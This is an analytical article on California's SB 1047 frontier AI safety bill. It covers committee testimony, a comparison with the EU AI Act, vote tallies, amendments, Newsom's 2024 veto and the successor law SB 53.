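Wiener thought liability was the opponents' real objection. He argued that the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced under tort law, which lets people sue over harm. If he released a model and someone used it to do something terrible, he said, the victims could already sue him. Unlike suits under the bill, these were not limited to the Attorney General, to large models or to damage above $500 million. He admitted that the law was "probably a little unsettled" and that nobody knew how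 the courts would rule.

Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those other lawsuits. "No," Wiener said. "No, it does not."

That answer matters more than the comparison because the bill's liability, though narrower in who could sue and over what, was added to existing liability, so a developer's total exposure could only grow. The bill also gave the Attorney General powers that an injured person would not have, including seeking civil penalties and the deletion of a model. Andreessen Horowitz added that contracts with users often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The bill's supporters replied in their summary that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care, and that the bill made this duty clearer for developers. Clearer rules can help companies comply, but they also make it easier to sue over violations.

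Wiener correctly denied that the bill imposed strict liability, which would make a developer pay even if it had acted reasonably. However, he overstated the bill's protections for developers. He said the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, but the amended bill also allowed action against an imminent threat. He also said that a developer who had done the evaluation was "protected," but a developer that tested a model thoroughly and found an unreasonable risk could still break the law by releasing it.

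### The comparison with Europe

Bauer-Kahan asked why a risk assessment in California was unreasonable if companies were going to comply with the EU AI Act. She said that models costing over $100 million would be sold internationally, and she believed the European law would demand significantly more than SB 1047.

Daylami replied that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the Act. She had "been told" that the bill went further in some respects but could not confirm this. Her answer was candid, and fair about the new amendments, but the comparison did not depend on them, because the bill had for months included the shutdown requirement and the checks on computing customers, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models contain neither.

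The Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties overlap heavily with SB 1047's. In other ways the European law reaches further:

- It presumes that a model needs the stricter rules above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also designate smaller models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.
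- Its idea of systemic risk is broader than California's list of critical harms, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Euronews (2024).
- Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation involving a $100 million model was $10 million.

Bauer-Kahan was therefore right that the largest developers would have to do much of this work anyway, though California did ask for some things Europe did not, as Daylami's informants had said. Bauer-Kahan was wrong to suggest that the Act would require a license for such models, since developers do not need advance permission to release them.

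The European rules had no practical force when the two women spoke, but they do now. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. According to Gao's 2026 article on the Act's enforcement, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028.

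### Waiting for Washington

Daylami had also told Bauer-Kahan that California might be going further than the federal government, which was "acting in the space" even if Congress was not. Bauer-Kahan asked which federal rules were enforceable, saying she knew of NIST guidelines but nothing binding that the bill would contradict.

Daylami did not name a rule, but said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal work produced and "then see if we need to build upon it." When asked, in effect, whether that might include enforcement, she said it was too early to speak for her members. She was concerned that the state and federal governments would end up with different standards.

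Daylami could have mentioned the binding reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order, though it did not require developers to make a model safer. Wiener said he had modeled parts of the bill on the order and "promptly got criticized for doing that."

The case for waiting was weaker because a federal law did not seem close. Irwin had asked about Jay Obernolte, a former Assembly colleague working on AI legislation in Congress. Wiener replied that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said a week earlier that he did not see anything significant on AI moving there.

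## Who spoke for CalChamber in Assembly Judiciary, and how did the committees vote?

Laura Bennett spoke for CalChamber when the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on July 2, 2024, two weeks after Daylami's Assembly testimony. According to CalMatters' transcript, Bennett said CalChamber's members took AI safety seriously but the bill went "far beyond safeguards." She said it made developers "guarantee that they can prevent certain harms" or face civil and criminal liability.

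She compared the bill to a road safety law that would make the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could misuse it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designer would then be "automatically liable" for any harm, even if the engine had no defect and the designer had nothing to do with the car.

Wiener said the bill did not impose strict liability and that it was "simply untrue" that developers had to guarantee anything. It required them to test for massive harms, certify that they had done so, and take steps to reduce any serious risk they found. He also used the comparison to defend the bill, saying that if someone crashes a plane into a building, the law holds that person responsible but also makes manufacturers design planes and engines with safety in mind.

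Wiener was right about the bill's text. Bennett's description of the certificate was also out of date, because the June amendments had removed the certificate stating that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. But most of Wiener's answer concerned companies that build whole cars and planes, while Bennett was talking about a supplier who cannot see what others will make with a part. Her comparison would be fairer if it described a law requiring engine makers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic misuse, including misuse by people who modify the engine. Such a law would demand a lot of engine makers, but far less than a guarantee that no such misuse would occur.

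Much of Bennett's case had already appeared in Daylami's two statements: the focus on developers, the misuse of models by third parties, the shutdown requirement and the threat to open source. The complaint about perjury came from CalChamber's March letter. The engine comparison and the warning that the bill would "upend traditional product liability law" were new. Bennett left out Daylami's call for a national standard and her objection to the computing thresholds.

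The second opposition witness, Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, took up Daylami's argument about dangerous models from abroad. He predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using overseas open-source models, probably Chinese ones, within a year. Three of the top six open models in Chatbot Arena, a ranking his lab had created, were already Chinese. This was more evidence than Daylami had offered, but it showed only that Chinese models were competitive, not that the bill would stop Californians from releasing their own models.

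Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether the state should rely on voluntary promises when the harms could be catastrophic. Stoica replied that both the risks and the tests were still hypothetical. He wanted the state to fund research into good tests, and said public pressure would then push companies to use them. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, answered that voluntary promises were unreliable. He pointed out that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that safety staff had left OpenAI.

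Patterson, who also sat on this committee, liked the idea of testing but worried that the penalties were "heavy handed" and might discourage investment. He asked whether Newsom would support the bill. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener said, adding that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

### The votes

The transcript ends with the bill on call, but the California Legislature's official history gives the final count. The May 6 count and most of the last column of the table below come from LegiScan's *Votes*.

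| Date (2024) | Vote | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations (to place on suspense file) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| May 21 | Senate floor | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8 | 0 | 3 |
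| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations | 11 | 3 | Not listed |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| August 29 | Senate floor (to accept the Assembly's amendments) | 30 | 9 | 1 |

Some accounts give slightly different totals for the last two votes. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name, confirms 48–16 for the Assembly vote.

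In California, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Bauer-Kahan could not declare the bill passed on June 18 when it had five votes, because her committee had 11 members and the bill needed six.

The tallies do not show why a member did not vote. Some members were at other hearings and some were undecided. In Senate Judiciary, the two who did not vote were evidently Wilk, who felt he did not know enough about the subject, and Niello, who would not support the bill as it stood, though he thought other governments might follow California's lead.

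For other members, not voting was closer to opposition. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists all three Republicans on the Assembly Privacy Committee (Patterson, Hoover and Diane Dixon) as absent on June 18, although Patterson and Hoover had spoken at the hearing. All three voted against the bill on the Assembly floor. The two senators who did not vote in Appropriations on May 16 were also Republicans, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

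Irwin voted for the bill in committee in June and against it in August. A year later, she told Wiener that she had been concerned about the balance between safety and "driving out innovation."

Irwin was one of seven Democrats who voted no on the Assembly floor, along with nine Republicans. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. No votes in the Senate rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Wiener had weakened the bill in between. An August article by CalChamber publicized Li's criticism, a letter opposing the bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and a statement against it by academic AI researchers.

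### What had changed by August

Wiener last amended the bill in August, before the floor votes. The table tracks the main provisions that Daylami had criticized in her testimony or in CalChamber's letters.

| Provision | In the final bill |
|---|---|
| Positive safety determination | Gone since the spring; the exemption that replaced it went in June |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Perjury clause dropped |
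| Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but a Board of Frontier Models remained and the state could still change the computing threshold |
| Responsibility for other people's misuse | Kept, with a duty of "reasonable care" |
| Full shutdown | Kept for models that the developer controls |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Kept |
| Safeguards and outside audits | Kept |
| Coverage based on computing power and cost | Kept |

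The duty of reasonable care replaced one of "reasonable assurance," which could sound like a promise about the result. In its floor alert, the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance of misuse. It could, because reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, does not require anyone to eliminate risk.

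Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that the bill had a new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than that modifying a model did not become a developer under the bill. This helped small companies that modify other people's models, but it also left the original developer responsible for more of the modified versions, so Daylami's complaint about downstream misuse was still partly valid.

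But CalChamber overstated that complaint. It told legislators that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" caused by a model built from theirs, although the bill covered only critical harms and required only reasonable care.

In the floor alert, CalChamber acknowledged that Wiener had dealt with perjury and the timing of the training rules, but said that most of its core concerns remained. In January 2025, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* described the removal of perjury as a change "on the periphery." That understates the amendment, because CalChamber had complained about criminal liability since March 2024, and Bennett had raised it near the start of her testimony in July.

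CalChamber also called the bill "a moving target," and it did not always keep up with its changes. In its August article, CalChamber still said that developers had to make a positive safety determination before training and that the Frontier Model Division would be in the Department of Technology, although neither had been true since June.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* traces the August amendments to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. Many groups had also pressed the same points, so it would be wrong to credit Daylami with the amendments.

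### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message, which CalChamber reprinted at length in its January 2025 review, has much in common with Daylami's case against the bill.

Newsom came closest to CalChamber's arguments when he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." CalChamber had made this argument in March, when no senator took it up. The bill would have left smaller models uncovered, but such a gap is usually a reason to extend a law rather than to have none. Newsom's answer was that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security."

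He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. Daylami had made a similar complaint in June, saying that a shutdown could reach harmless products and was "not a risk-based approach." The objection is partly fair, since the bill regulated models rather than particular uses. But a general-purpose model that writes emails may also be able to help someone build a weapon, so a developer cannot judge the danger from the email product alone.

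Newsom disagreed with Daylami about who should act. Daylami had asked the state to wait and see what the federal government produced. Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, provided that the state based it on evidence.

Newsom also did not accept that the state should regulate only harmful uses. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. CalChamber preferred that the state require "certain best practices," prohibit particular applications and punish bad actors. Newsom did not mention jailbreaks, the shutdown switch or liability for what third parties do, all of which Daylami had stressed.

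Well before the veto, at a summit in Berkeley in May 2024, Newsom warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it overregulated AI. He said this after Daylami testified in the Senate but before she spoke in the Assembly. He had also heard from many other people on both sides, so the overlap between his message and her arguments does not show that she persuaded him.

### The law that followed

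On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group to recommend rules for advanced AI. Its members included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener put its main recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the 10^26-operation threshold and the concern with catastrophic harm. It also kept written safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection, enforcement by the Attorney General and the plan for CalCompute. It left out the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the checks on computing customers and the new state board.

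The main difference is that SB 53 relies on publicity. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report on the risks of each new model, but the law does not require specific precautions. Under the July version, developers only had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener told the committee that there was "no new liability for harms."

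In January 2025, CalChamber had offered to support reasonable safety frameworks that did not regulate the models themselves, and SB 53 came close to that. But when Daylami testified on the bill on July 16, her position was "opposed unless amended," according to CalMatters' transcript. She thanked Wiener and his staff for their outreach, which she contrasted with the year before, and said there was room to work on some of the issues.

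She again argued that size was a poor measure of risk, and this time she could cite Newsom's veto message. She also wanted narrower definitions and a chance for companies to correct violations before facing penalties. She feared that detailed disclosures would help attackers, though the bill already let companies redact information to protect cybersecurity or public safety.

Her strongest objection was to outside audits, which the committee had just added to the bill with a start date of 2030. She said that nobody understood the technology better than the developers. That may be true, but the auditors' job was to check whether a company had followed its own safety protocol, which would not require knowing more about AI than its engineers did. The final law dropped the audits. It also limited the full set of duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million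 in the July version.

Congress still has not passed the national standard that Daylami wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.
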